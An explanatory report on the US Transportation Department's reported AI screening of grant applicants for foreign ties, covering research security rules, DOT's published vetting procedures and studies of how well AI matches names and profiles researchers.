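# The US Transportation Department's use of AI to screen research grant applicants for links to foreign adversaries

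## Why the US government checks research grant applicants for foreign ties

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) is using artificial intelligence to screen the people and organizations that apply for its research grants. Graham (2026), in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, reported in October that the department is deepening its background checks to find links to potential adversaries. Such checks are part of research security, the measures that government and universities take to protect publicly funded research from theft and improper foreign influence. Understanding DOT's screening requires some knowledge of the research security rules that the White House and Congress have built up for federal agencies since 2021.

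Reviewers look for foreign ties, which are any links between an applicant and a foreign body, such as a job, funding, ownership, a contract or joint research. A tie may be harmless, and telling harmless ties from the rest is a recurring difficulty.

### How a grant is awarded, and what agencies fear

A federal research grant starts with a public call for applications. A university or other research institution submits a proposal naming the scientists who would lead the work, officials and outside reviewers judge it, and the agency decides whether to fund it. The money reaches scientists through their institutions, according to *Research Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The institution is the formal applicant, so if an agency is worried about a professor's second job abroad, the university usually has to respond.

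GAO reviewed only the five agencies that distributed more than 94 percent of federal money for outside research in fiscal 2023: the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. DOT was among the agencies that distributed the rest, so GAO's findings are only a rough guide to DOT.

The most obvious fear is theft of unpublished research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites a 2015 FBI report on what a university loses to such theft. A rival who gets the data first can make years of work obsolete, and a sponsor who paid to reach the market first has in effect lost its money.

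Undisclosed foreign funding is another concern. When a researcher leaves a foreign grant off an application, the agency cannot see whether another government is already paying for the same work, or what that government expects in return. Researchers may also have what officials call conflicts of commitment, which are conflicting obligations to two or more employers. Sometimes the conflict is only over time, since nobody can work full time in two countries at once. It is more serious when one employer expects the researcher to share the other employer's information or withhold information from that employer. A conflict of interest is narrower, and arises when a financial interest of the researcher, a spouse or a dependent child could directly and significantly affect the research.

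It is hard to say how common these problems are. GAO reports that the National Institutes of Health had logged 657 allegations of improper foreign influence by November 2024, 570 of them involving China. Some cases ended in lost funding or criminal convictions, but the allegations were in biomedical research, so the count doesn't measure how often the problem arises among people who study bridges or traffic.

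### Why the rules follow people instead of papers

The government's older way of protecting secret work is to classify the information and control who may see it. Most university research is deliberately kept outside that system. In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-189, under which the results of federally funded fundamental research (basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish) should be widely available. If national security requires a restriction, the government should classify the work. That policy remains largely in place, and agencies now also require grantees to make publications and the supporting data free to the public without delay.

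An agency that funds open research cannot keep the results from foreign readers, and does not intend to. But it can choose whom it funds and on what terms. So the present rules, as the Congressional Research Service puts it, mostly address "certain relationships and behaviors" of researchers, and any limit on foreign access to the results would be only indirect.

Checking a researcher's outside jobs can protect data before publication, know-how that is never published, and the honesty of the application, but it can't stop a foreign government from reading the finished paper. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the 1985 principles in 2024. It found that civilian innovation now matters more to military strength and that academic research has moved closer to the market, but it concluded that the principles still hold. Rules that deter foreign-born scientists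 and engineers could also weaken the research the rules are meant to protect, since the Institute for Defense Analyses estimates that more than a fifth of the US science and engineering workforce is foreign-born. The Congressional Research Service treats it as an open question whether the information agencies collect helps them find real vulnerabilities.

### Disclosure: the 2021 memorandum

President Trump set the disclosure rules on January 14, 2021, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (NSPM-33). He told the heads of agencies that fund research to require disclosures from the people who shape that research. A disclosure is an applicant's signed statement of their positions, funding and affiliations, including foreign ones.

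Lead scientists and other key personnel must report their employment and affiliations, all other support for their research, any participation in (or application to) programs sponsored by foreign governments, and every titled appointment, even an unpaid or honorary one. "Support" includes cash, laboratory space, equipment and students paid by someone else. Peer reviewers must report all of this except the other support. Agencies may demand to see the contract for a foreign program, and they are supposed to give people a reasonable chance to correct mistakes. The possible consequences of a violation under the memorandum range from taking one person off a project to ending the grant or barring the researcher from federal funding.

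Another provision required agencies to set policies on registering funded researchers with a service that gives each of them a permanent digital identifier, which makes it easier to tell apart people with the same name. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run their own research security programs.

Congress wrote a disclosure requirement into law the same month, but the National Science Foundation did not release common forms for it until November 2023. One form covers a scientist's biography and the other covers current and pending support. In February 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told every agency spending over $100 million a year on outside research to use them. Applicants may still leave out foreign money that does not support their research, and graduate students typically do not have to fill in the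 forms.

Neither NSPM-33 nor the 2021 statute gives agencies a common test for when an honestly reported tie becomes a danger. The stated purpose of the disclosure forms is to judge qualifications, workload and overlap between projects, but the Congressional Research Service observes that agencies seem to concentrate on catching researchers who knowingly left something out. Catching omissions is a narrower task than judging risk, and probably better suited to software, because it involves comparing a form with other records.

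### The ban on malign talent programs

Congress went further in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which restricts participation in foreign talent recruitment programs. In these programs, a foreign government or institution offers scientists pay, research money, titles or travel. The act bars agency staff from joining any such program. Researchers on federal grants must disclose any they are in, and they may not take part in malign ones.

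Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, a program is "malign" if it meets two tests. First, the researcher must receive something of value in exchange for one of nine listed acts or conditions. These include passing on nonpublic information without authorization, recruiting others into the program, hiding participation from the employer, and signing a contract that is nearly impossible to leave. Second, the sponsor must be a country of concern, an entity based in one, or an institution or program on certain Defense Department lists. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any others that the Secretary of State adds.

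In one hypothetical case, an engineer at a US university gives a talk on pavement materials at an open conference in Beijing, then writes a recommendation for a Chinese student who asked for one. Both are foreign ties in the loose sense, but the U.S. Code expressly protects both activities from the ban unless a listed institution or program funds, organizes or manages them. In another, a colleague accepts a paid part-time chair at a Chinese university under a contract that forbids telling the US employer about it. That arrangement meets both parts of the definition, yet on a faculty web page the chair might look like any visiting appointment. Public records tend to show who the sponsor is, but few outsiders ever see the contract terms that make a program malign.

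Anyone who contributes substantively to the project and whom the agency designates as a "covered individual" must certify, when applying and every year of the award, that they are not in a malign program. The institution must certify that it has told its people about the rule and that they have complied. Applicants must also complete research security training each year. Congress required agencies to apply these requirements without targeting anyone by race, ethnicity or national origin.

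The ban applies to current participation. For someone who has left a program, the 2024 White House guidance lets agencies use mitigation, which means setting conditions that allow an award to go ahead despite a risk, such as ending an outside appointment. In a harsher example from GAO, an agency has the university replace a researcher who has large financial interests in Chinese companies.

### Due diligence on small firms

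The third set of rules covers companies. The Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR) requires agencies with outside research budgets of $100 million or more to reserve 3.2 percent of that money for small firms. Agencies with outside research budgets of $1 billion or more must also take part in the Small Business Technology Transfer program (STTR), which funds joint work between small firms and research institutions.

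In the SBIR and STTR Extension Act of 2022, Congress ordered every agency with either program to set up due diligence on the firms that apply. Agencies must examine, among other things, foreign ownership and the financial ties of the company and its employees to foreign countries, persons or entities. The rules for universities under NSPM-33 and the CHIPS Act rely first on what applicants report about themselves, while the SBIR and STTR rules require the agency to do its own checks.

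A due diligence review is an agency's check of an applicant's disclosures and background before it makes an award. Much of it depends on record matching, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same person or organization. Suppose an applicant shares a name with someone who wrote a paper at a Chinese military university. If the reviewer or the software treats them as one person, the applicant gets a flag, which leads to closer review. A flag is not a finding of wrongdoing. It is a false positive if they are different people and the applicant has no tie of the kind sought. AI used in these reviews may count as "high-impact," the White House budget office's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must apply extra safeguards to high-impact AI.

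### Which rules bind DOT

NSPM-33 covers DOT. The president addressed it to the Secretary of Transportation, among other officials, and its disclosure requirements apply to research funding agencies of any size.

The CHIPS Act's talent-program rules probably apply to DOT. They bind each "Federal research agency", which the U.S. Code defines as one that spends over $100 million a year on outside research, in 2022 dollars. *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists DOT among the 11 agencies that run an SBIR program, which is compulsory at almost the same figure, but not among the six that run STTR. DOT's outside research budget is therefore probably between $100 million and $1 billion. This doesn't prove that the act applies, because the SBIR threshold is based on budgets and the CHIPS Act threshold on inflation-adjusted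 spending. The due diligence duty does apply to DOT, which must vet the firms that apply to its SBIR program.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The framework for universities has stayed in place, and agencies have implemented it at different speeds. By August 2025 four of the five largest funders had adopted the common forms, and the National Institutes of Health planned to follow by January 2026 after a postponement. The Department of Energy's *Prohibition on Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program Participation* aligned the department's older ban with the government-wide definition for fiscal 2025. Training rules were in force at Energy and Agriculture by September 2025 and due at the National Science Foundation that October, according to the *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025) from COGR, an association of research universities.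 Agencies also had to give the White House plans by January 2025 for the security programs that large institutions must run. None of those plans was public by November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies* (2026).

The small-business rules changed much more, because Congress widened the checks when it renewed SBIR and STTR. Authority for both programs had lapsed for six months when President Trump signed the renewal on April 13, 2026, and it now runs to September 30, 2031. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record (2026), directs agencies to evaluate whether a firm poses a security risk "for any reason", using due diligence, the firm's disclosures, and help from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Reviewers must now also look at investments, licensing deals, joint ventures and business relationships involving countries of concern.

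Agencies must also check each firm against eight government watch lists, and refuse an award if they determine that the firm has a security risk connecting it to a listed person or entity, or to a listed entity's affiliates. Some of the lists name companies that work with the Chinese military, two cover telecommunications equipment, and two concern goods made with forced labor, so not every match has to do with stolen research. Tracing affiliates through layers of ownership by hand is slow, which gives agencies a practical reason to try software.

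In July 2026, CBS News reported in *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* that the State Department was cracking down on universities that accept money from entities on watch lists. Members of the current Congress have also introduced bills on malign talent programs and on federally funded collaboration with certain foreign entities.

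## What the Transportation Department is reported to be doing, and what its documents show

The evidence that DOT screens research grant applicants with AI comes from Graham's news article, which ran in Defense One on October 15, 2026, and also in the government technology outlet Nextgov/FCW. The article describes DOT as "deepening" its background checks, which implies that the department already ran some. It refers to links to "potential adversaries", a looser phrase than the legal term "country of concern", so it is unclear whether DOT limits its search to the four countries that US research law names.

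It is unclear which office does the screening, what software it uses, who supplies that software, which records the software searches, and at what stage it runs. It is also unclear who decides what happens after an applicant is flagged. "AI" could mean a program that compares names with a watch list or a language model that reads a scientist's publications, and these would make different kinds of mistakes. These gaps do not show that DOT is keeping the details secret.

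The two outlets' headlines also differ on whom DOT screens, with Defense One's referring to grant applicants and Nextgov/FCW's to grant recipients. If both are accurate, DOT is checking researchers it already funds as well as applicants, but a one-word difference between headlines is weak evidence of that.

DOT's own funding documents are more detailed and describe the checks that applicants to two research programs faced in the ten months before the article appeared. Neither document describes using AI to screen applicants, and it is not established that the reported screening covers either program.

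### The university centers

The larger of the two is the University Transportation Centers program. Each center is a group of at least two US colleges or universities that does research, trains students and tries to put its results into use. DOT made the first awards to ten universities in 1988 and says 100 different universities have received grants since then.

The *University Transportation Centers Program FY 2025 Notice of Funding Opportunity*, published by the U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) on December 22, 2025, sets out the current terms. Congress authorized $82 million for 35 competitively chosen centers in fiscal 2026 and provided another $19 million a year for the program, though in recent years less than the authorized amount has been available. In an earlier round, then-Secretary Pete Buttigieg announced up to $435 million for 34 centers, according to the trade publication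 Metro Magazine. By December 2025 only 30 centers held grants, and DOT reopened the competition for the five vacant places.

One of the five grants, worth $2.9 million in its first year, was for a regional center covering New Jersey, New York, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The other four, worth just under $2 million each in the first year, were for Tier 1 centers, which can be anywhere in the country. With two more annual payments, the five grants could total about $33 million. DOT tentatively planned to make the awards on May 1, 2026, five and a half months before Graham's article, so the notice is a useful baseline for how the department vetted universities beforehand.

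The topics DOT suggested for the research it hoped to fund include artificial intelligence, quantum technologies, robotics, drones, networked sensors and hypersonic travel. Several have obvious military uses, which gives the department some reason to care who else funds its researchers.

Foreign universities cannot belong to a center, because DOT considers only applications from consortia made up entirely of US nonprofit colleges and universities. DOT must also approve foreign travel in advance if grant or matching money pays for it. So any worrying foreign tie is likely to involve an individual researcher, an outside partner on a particular project, or funding.

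A regional center has to match DOT's grant dollar for dollar, and a Tier 1 center has to raise half the amount of its grant. Almost all of this must come from non-federal sources, in cash or in kind, and outside partners may contribute. To save space, DOT tells applicants to leave out these funders' letters of commitment and keep them on file for audits. An application can therefore show how much outside money a center expects without including the letters that would identify the funders.

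Panels of experts from DOT and the transportation research community rate each application as Highly Recommended, Recommended or Not Recommended. The heads of DOT's agencies then propose the winners, and the Secretary of Transportation makes the final choice. The notice doesn't specifically assign any of them to look for foreign ties.

### What the 2025 risk review could catch

It does provide for a risk review before an award, in which the program office checks any information about the applicant in two federal databases. The first is the System for Award Management (SAM), where organizations must register to seek federal money. The second is the Federal Awardee Performance and Integrity Information System (FAPIIS), where agencies record serious failures on earlier awards and organizations can comment on what agencies have reported about them.

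An applicant with more than $10 million in federal contracts and grants must also report in SAM certain civil, criminal and administrative proceedings that were related to a federal award and ended within the past five years. The table applies these rules to hypothetical cases.

| Situation | Would the two databases show it? |
|---|---|
| The university seriously breached the terms of an earlier federal award | Yes, if the agency reported it |
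| An agency began proceedings to bar the university from federal funding | Yes, if the agency reported them |
| The university settled a case over foreign money that it failed to report on a federal grant | Possibly, if the university is above the $10 million threshold and the case is recent enough |
| A professor holds a secret paid post at a Chinese university | No, unless it has already led to a recorded case against the US university |
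| A professor writes papers with scientists at a Chinese military university | No |
| A company that supplies matching money has a Chinese owner | No, because the review covers the applicant and not its funders |

The review examines organizations' past records. This is a sensible way to avoid funding a university that mishandled its last grant, but it would miss nearly all the foreign ties that the research security rules address. The notice does not commit the program office to looking up individual professors.

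The rest of the application would not fill the gap. DOT wanted a curriculum vitae for the center's director and each key staff member, but limited each to two pages on their "most relevant qualifications". A professor could leave out an unpaid title at a foreign university to save space. The required contents do not include the common disclosure forms described earlier or a certification that nobody is in a malign foreign talent recruitment program.

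That is surprising, given that NSPM-33 covers DOT and the CHIPS Act probably does. But DOT may still have collected the information. Applicants had to promise to comply with all applicable federal laws and policies, and DOT reserved the right to ask them for more material. It could also have collected disclosures when it drew up the grant agreements.

DOT told applicants to leave out birth dates, home addresses and Social Security numbers, because the public might obtain the applications through a freedom of information request. This protects researchers' privacy, but it would also make it harder for any software that worked from the applications to match researchers to other records. For a professor with a common name, the software would have little more than an employer and a short career history to use, unless the CV included a permanent researcher identifier.

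DOT would not be the only agency to find existing lists inadequate. GAO found in January 2024 that agencies used different tools to vet applicants. The agencies relied on available lists to see which organizations could not receive US funding, and wanted more guidance on how to tell whether an organization was foreign.

### The small-business program

Small firms face a much more thorough review. The Volpe Center, a DOT research arm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs the department's share of the SBIR program. Its *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* contains the 2026 terms and combines the June 3 call for proposals with a minor correction from later that month.

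DOT expected to make about 12 first-phase awards of up to $200,000 each, for six months of work on problems such as lithium-ion battery fires, traffic congestion and freight forecasting. Firms that complete this phase can compete for a second contract of up to $1.5 million over two years. The 2026 round is about as large as one in August 2024, when DOT planned to award $2.4 million to 12 firms (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. DOT Awards $2.4 Million to 12 Small Businesses*, 2024). Even if all 12 firms in the new round won the largest second-phase contract, the total would be about $20 million over two and a half years, a quarter of what Congress authorized for the university centers in fiscal 2026 alone.

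DOT awards SBIR money only as contracts, but Graham's article refers to research grants. If Graham means "grants" strictly, the AI screening belongs to some other program. But journalists and officials often call any research award a grant, and the SBIR review is the closest match to the article among DOT's published procedures.

The review starts with a form on which every firm must disclose its ties to China and other foreign countries, along with those of the lead scientist and other key people, including subcontractors and consultants. A firm that submits two proposals must fill in two forms, because the people may differ. Foreign involvement does not in itself disqualify a firm, but a firm that fails to disclose it may lose the award.

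DOT then uses the form and the proposal to assess security risk. According to the Volpe Center, the assessment covers the foreign ownership and business links that Congress told agencies to examine, along with the firm's cybersecurity practices, patents and employees, and any affiliations its owners or key personnel have in a country of concern.

If the review finds that a firm should be ineligible because of a security risk, DOT will not consider its proposal, regardless of scientific merit. After the award, firms must report changes to their disclosures within 30 days, and those with second-phase contracts must submit an updated form before they receive more than half of the money. DOT will demand repayment if it considers a firm's material misstatement or change of ownership a risk to national security.

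The solicitation names only the form and the proposal as sources of information for this review. But it would be hard to analyze a firm's patents, employees and owners from its own paperwork, especially if the aim is to find something the firm left out. Reviewers probably search other records too, which makes the SBIR review a plausible place for DOT to use AI.

The dates also fit loosely. DOT aimed to choose firms within 90 days of the July 7 deadline, by October 5, and to make the awards within 180 days, by early January 2027. Graham's article came out ten days after the first target. The department may well have been reviewing small firms around that time, but the timing is weak evidence that the article is about them.

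Both programs take applications through Valid Eval, an online system for submitting and evaluating proposals. The SBIR solicitation warns that contractors who run the system may need access to the files. Neither document describes Valid Eval as a tool for finding foreign ties, so there is no basis for assuming it is the AI in Graham's article.

### DOT's list of AI uses, and two possible confusions

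Federal agencies have to report how they use AI, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) publishes its reports as datasets. The long-running dataset is the *Department of Transportation Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022). DOT last modified it on February 1, 2026, and it covers the period up to January 28.

The reporting period for a newer dataset, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), ran only from October 1 to November 15, 2025. DOT modified the dataset on October 22, 2026, a week after Graham's article, but that doesn't mean that it added the tools it was using by then. "Super Intelligence" seems to be just a new label for artificial intelligence, because the catalog entry cites the same law, executive order and White House memorandum as the older inventory.

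It is unclear whether either inventory includes the grant screening. Its absence would be only weak evidence against Graham's report, since DOT could have started using the tool after both reporting periods ended. An entry would be much stronger evidence, because the department itself would be acknowledging that the tool exists.

Some other DOT activities could be mistaken for the screening program. In July 2026, Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said that AI helps the department review grant applications, but his remark was not about security. Reviewing proposals and investigating applicants' backgrounds are different tasks, and an agency could easily use software for one without the other.

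DOT has also sought software to monitor foreign ownership of companies that move freight or passengers. A May 2026 contract notice, *Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence (FOCI) Monitoring* (2026), called for a module that would update these carriers' risk profiles using their foreign ownership disclosures and legal developments. The notice does not concern research security, so at most it shows that another part of DOT wants to automate a similar kind of check.

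### How firm the picture is

- Confirmed: in its published terms, DOT provides for a security review of small research firms that can block an award. For the university centers, it committed itself in December 2025 only to checking two databases. The use of AI to look for links to potential adversaries rests on Graham's reporting.
- Inferred: the AI screening goes further than that two-database check, and small-firm reviews are a likely use for it.
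- Not established: which programs the AI screening covers, how it works, how often it flags the wrong people, and whether any applicant has lost an award because of it.

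## How AI screening for foreign ties works, and how its parts perform in tests

Software that looks for foreign ties has to do roughly what a human reviewer does. The Pentagon and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory, have published material on how their reviewers work. It is not established that DOT follows either agency's approach, so the steps below describe the general method rather than DOT's own.

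### From a disclosure to a flag

In a hypothetical case, Wei Zhang, a civil engineer at a US state university, applies for a grant to study sensors that detect cracks in bridges.

Screening starts with Zhang's disclosure, which lists the university job, another federal grant, and a visiting post at a civilian university in China that ended in 2019. Nair (2023) explained in *Policy for Risk-Based Security Reviews of Fundamental Research*, a briefing from the Pentagon's basic research office, that reviewers there look only at proposals already selected for technical merit. At a minimum, they must check the disclosures and the application form against public information.

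The next step is to gather that information. NIST's list of public sources includes Google Scholar and Web of Science for papers, LinkedIn for careers, Pitchbook and Crunchbase for investors, and a combined US list of restricted companies and people. It also includes an Australian think tank's tracker of Chinese institutions that do military research. Reviewers may also search patents and universities' foreign-language web pages. In Zhang's case, the search finds 140 papers on sensors by "Wei Zhang" or "W. Zhang", some from a military university in China, and a Chinese web page that still lists the visiting post with no end date.

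The software next has to identify which papers are the applicant's, because two engineers named Wei Zhang wrote them. The other Wei Zhang has worked at the military university for ten years. The two write their given names with different Chinese characters, but the journals print only the Latin spelling, which is "Wei" for both. The engineers also share one co-author, and the software treats them as the same person.

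The software extracts the institution, role and dates of each tie from the matched records. It compares these with the disclosure and finds two discrepancies, an unreported job at a military university and a visiting post that looks current. It rates the case high risk and passes it to an analyst.

The analyst notices that the applicant was teaching in the US while the other Zhang was supervising students in China, and that the two have different permanent researcher identifiers. A letter from the Chinese university confirms that the visiting post ended in 2019. These findings resolve both discrepancies. Better record matching would have prevented only the one about the military university, because the visiting post looked current only because a web page was out of date.

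Agencies tried parts of this before language models were good enough to help. In October 2022, the National Science Foundation was about to search several large databases for scientists who had not disclosed foreign ties, according to the University of Illinois' *NSF Hopes Big Data Will Finger Grantees Not Reporting Foreign Support* (2022). Database searches work best on structured fields, such as an author's name or a grant number. A language model can also read prose in many languages, so it can find a job title on a Chinese faculty page or a funder's name in a paper's acknowledgements. It can compare two people's careers as well as the spelling of their names, and it can summarize its findings for the analyst. However, it can misread a sentence and include the mistake in a convincing summary.

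Companies already sell tools for this work. Digital Science, a research data company, claims in *Securing the R&D Edge* that its AI can map researchers' networks and flag suspicious affiliations or undisclosed funding. Xapien claims that its background research software produces a full report in minutes from just a name, and that it distinguishes between people who share a name. It is not established that DOT uses either product.

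### How reviewers grade a tie

NIST sorts applications into three levels of risk. An application is low risk if the research is fundamental and has no military use, and if reviewers find no foreign ownership or influence, no malign foreign affiliation and no conflict of interest. The only remedy is training about threats. Medium-risk features include applied research, a possible military use and a *previous* malign affiliation. The applicant may then have to give up a conflicting post or accept limits on access to the work. High-risk features include an *existing* malign affiliation, proprietary research and a failure to disclose. At that level, NIST denies or reassigns the applicant. Its staff weigh risks against benefits and settle the rating by consensus, without calculating a score.

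The Pentagon's rules are more exact. The current version is the Department of War's (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026). It covers talent programs, funding, patents, and links to organizations on any of 13 government lists. The table below simplifies its main rules.

| What reviewers find | What follows |
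|---|---|
| The researcher is now in a malign foreign talent recruitment program | No award |
| The project itself involves working with an organization on one of the lists | No award |
| The researcher was in a malign program within the past five years | Mitigation required |
| The researcher received money from a country of concern within the past five years | Mitigation required |
| The researcher held a post, even an honorary one, at a listed organization within the past five years | Mitigation required |
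| The researcher wrote a paper within the past five years with someone from a listed organization | Mitigation required, but not a basis for rejection |
| The researcher wrote a paper with someone at a Chinese university that is on no list, and who is in no malign program | No mitigation |
| The researcher's only post at a listed organization ended more than five years ago | No mitigation |

Co-authorship with a scientist in China therefore does not bar an award. If the co-author's university isn't on a list and the co-author isn't in a malign program, the Pentagon requires nothing. If the university is on a list, the agency has to set conditions, which in Nair's examples range from training and more frequent reports to replacing someone on the project. The Pentagon is lenient because a shared byline is weak evidence of an obligation. Two people can appear on the same paper without ever having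 met or shared data. But the Pentagon won't pay for new research with a listed organization, so an applicant whose past co-authorship is acceptable may still be barred from working with the same colleague on the next project.

The dates of a tie can matter as much as the tie. Zhang's visiting post ended in 2019, so the Pentagon would require no mitigation for it even if the Chinese university were on a list. If the software treated the post as current because the web page gives no dates, the same post would require mitigation.

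The Pentagon has also changed its date rules, replacing the fixed cutoffs it used in 2023 (October 10, 2019 and August 9, 2022) with a moving five-year window. Mitigation, previously "suggested" for papers with co-authors at listed organizations, is now required. Because the Pentagon uses the lists in force at the time of review, a paper can become a problem after publication if the co-author's university is added to a list. A screening tool must therefore combine the date of the tie with current lists, and someone has to update the tool whenever the rules change.

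DOT may grade ties differently. Georgia Tech (2025) named six federal bodies with their own risk matrices, including the Energy Department and NASA but not DOT. This is weak evidence, since a university's list may be incomplete. Agencies' matrices differ enough that Utah State University's *Risk Matrix Reference Guide* (2026) compares them side by side for researchers.

### Telling namesakes apart

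Every later step depends on record matching, which is especially difficult with Chinese names. About 87 percent of China's population shares the 100 most common surnames, and names written with different characters can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet.

In *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, She, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals with a second version that had romanized names and English text. Romanization reduced the number of distinct names from 81,177 to 68,601. Their software then attributed two papers with the same author name to one person if the papers shared a co-author or an institution, one cited the other, or their content was very similar. Two native speakers of Chinese checked 80 pairs by hand.

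In this small sample, every match the software made using Chinese characters was correct, a precision of 1.0. With romanized names, two matches were wrong, and precision was 0.953. Recall, the share of true matches the software found, was about 0.8 with either form of the name. In grant screening, each missed match could mean overlooking a real tie.

The result for romanized names is probably too favorable. All 80 pairs had identical names in Chinese characters, so the sample included no pairs like the two Wei Zhangs, whose names match only in the Latin alphabet. Human checkers also struggle; the two reviewers initially disagreed about four of the pairs, and one could not decide on another six.

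Choi (2026) ran into the same problem in DOT's own field while studying 120,323 papers from 34 transportation journals for *Beyond coauthorship*. Only 57 percent of the authors had an ORCID, the most common permanent researcher identifier. In OpenAlex, the free database of research papers that Choi used, one record for a "Long Chen" combines several people and lists more than 490 works from over 120 institutions. At Tongji University in Shanghai, Choi found different transportation researchers who share a name and have three or four co-authors in common. The method that She and colleagues used would merge them, because it requires only one shared co-author.

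*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), however, reports a hand check of 100 researchers in which OpenAlex had assigned papers correctly 96 percent of the time. Those researchers had all published at leading machine learning conferences by 2012, when fewer Chinese scientists took part, so the check was easier than one on today's transportation researchers would be.

Choi also used two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, to check whether 372 borderline pairs of author records each belonged to one person. The input included each author's main journals, a few paper titles and the surnames of shared co-authors. The models' answers matched on only 157 pairs (42 percent), and 96 of those matches were "unsure". Both models labeled seven pairs as the same person with high confidence. Six of those labels were correct, but the seventh pair was two Korean researchers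 with different given names and overlapping collaborators.

"Unsure" is often the correct answer when the evidence is thin. An AI agent in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) mostly withheld judgment on names that several people or places share, and its few disagreements with the answer key mostly involved namesakes. An agency then has to decide what to do with applicants the software cannot classify. If it flags all of them, it will flag many people just for having common names.

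Language models do much better when the records contain more than a name and a career. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) built a test from 755,540 pairs of records, mostly from sanctions lists and registers of politicians. In one pair, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have the same name but different fathers and national ID numbers. A conventional matching program gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

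The conventional program wrongly matched about 62 percent of the pairs that analysts had judged to be different. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly matched about 4 percent of them and missed about 1 percent of the true matches. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4o, because operators had set the conventional program to catch every possible match and let analysts remove the false ones. But the gap is large, and the pairs were difficult because an earlier filter had removed the obvious mismatches.

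Of the matching tests, this one most resembles checking a company or a person against a government list. It is less like checking a professor's publications, because scientific papers don't give an author's ID number or father's name, and DOT told applicants to its university centers to leave out birth dates.

Matching errors also disproportionately affect people with Asian surnames. *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015) found that they were 17 percent of authors in a set of biology papers but between 62 and 69 percent of those misidentified when names were matched by surname and initials. Requiring full names helps. *A Knowledge Graph Embeddings based Approach for Author Name Disambiguation using Literals* (2022) examined a sample of 50 wrong matches and found that most involved common Asian surnames and that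 a full-name rule would have removed all the real errors. Such a rule cannot, however, separate people who share a full name, such as the two Wei Zhangs.

### Reading affiliations and researching people

After matching, the software has to read the records correctly. The simplest part is finding where an author works. For *AtlasNLP* (2026), reviewers checked an automated system that extracts the countries of authors' institutions. On 100 papers, it produced 130 country labels, of which 126 were right, and it missed three. It found the main country every time, and secondary affiliations caused at least some of the errors. Such errors matter in grant screening because the reviewer is often trying to find an applicant's second job.

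Sometimes the second job is missing from the data. *Paper Copilot* (2025), a project that tracks AI conferences, compared the information that conferences release and reported that some submission records give only one affiliation per author even when the finished paper lists several. A tool that reads the papers themselves has an advantage here over one that searches a database.

Understanding what a tie means is harder. C4ISRNET (2026), a defense news outlet, described two mistakes in a September 2025 report by a Republican-led House committee. The committee had used AI tools to help find military-funded research with Chinese partners. It named a state laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. It also treated a paper on transistors as Pentagon-funded because the paper referred to other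 Pentagon-funded work. It is unclear whether software or a person made these mistakes, but a tool that scans acknowledgements and references for funders' names could easily make them.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on the whole job of researching a person. They wanted to show a threat to privacy, but their setup looks a lot like grant screening. They gave several AI tools the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists, who had consented, then checked by hand every fact the tools reported.

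| Tool | Facts reported per person | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% |
| The team's own research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% |
| The same agent, running on GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% |
| The same agent, running on Qwen3 | 19 | 78% |
| GPT-4o with web search and reasoning | 9 | 92% |
| Perplexity's research tool | 5 | 54% |
| Qwen3 Coder's research tool | 10 | 27% |
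| Meta AI's research tool | 18 | Under 1% |

The best agent found six times as many facts as the human experts and took about as long, 21 minutes compared with 18. But at 93 percent accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains six or seven false ones. One false statement about a job in China could be enough to get an applicant flagged. An analyst would have to check each important statement against its source, which uses up some of the time the software saved.

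These models are from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably do better. But the tools differ so much that an outsider who knows only that a screening system uses AI can tell almost nothing about its accuracy. The test also used computer scientists, who are easy subjects because they leave a long public trail, and it did not measure how many foreign ties the tools missed.

### Whether models treat names differently

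A name can cause an unfair flag when one person is mistaken for another. A model might also judge the same evidence differently depending on the name or nationality attached to it.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gives some indirect evidence on whether names associated with a nationality affect how models perform. Researchers gave 29 models logic problems with names from seven nationality groups, and compared the scores with those on the same kind of problem using the letters X and Y. The largest gap was at most 4.7 percentage points for 23 of the models, but much larger for a few. One model refused to answer 46 percent of the problems with Indian names and 87 percent of those with Japanese names.

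*Characterizing Bias* (2025) describes another experiment, in which models chose from lists of 20 candidates, half with names typical of Taiwan and half with names typical of mainland China. Most models favored the Taiwanese names, even when the lists had the same balance of men and women.

Both tests differ greatly from vetting a grant applicant. They show that a name can change a model's output when the name should be irrelevant, but not how often that would happen in an agency's own system. An agency could test this more directly by running the same file twice with only the name changed and comparing the risk grades. It could also remove names before grading, since the software needs them only for matching.

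### Why most flags can be wrong

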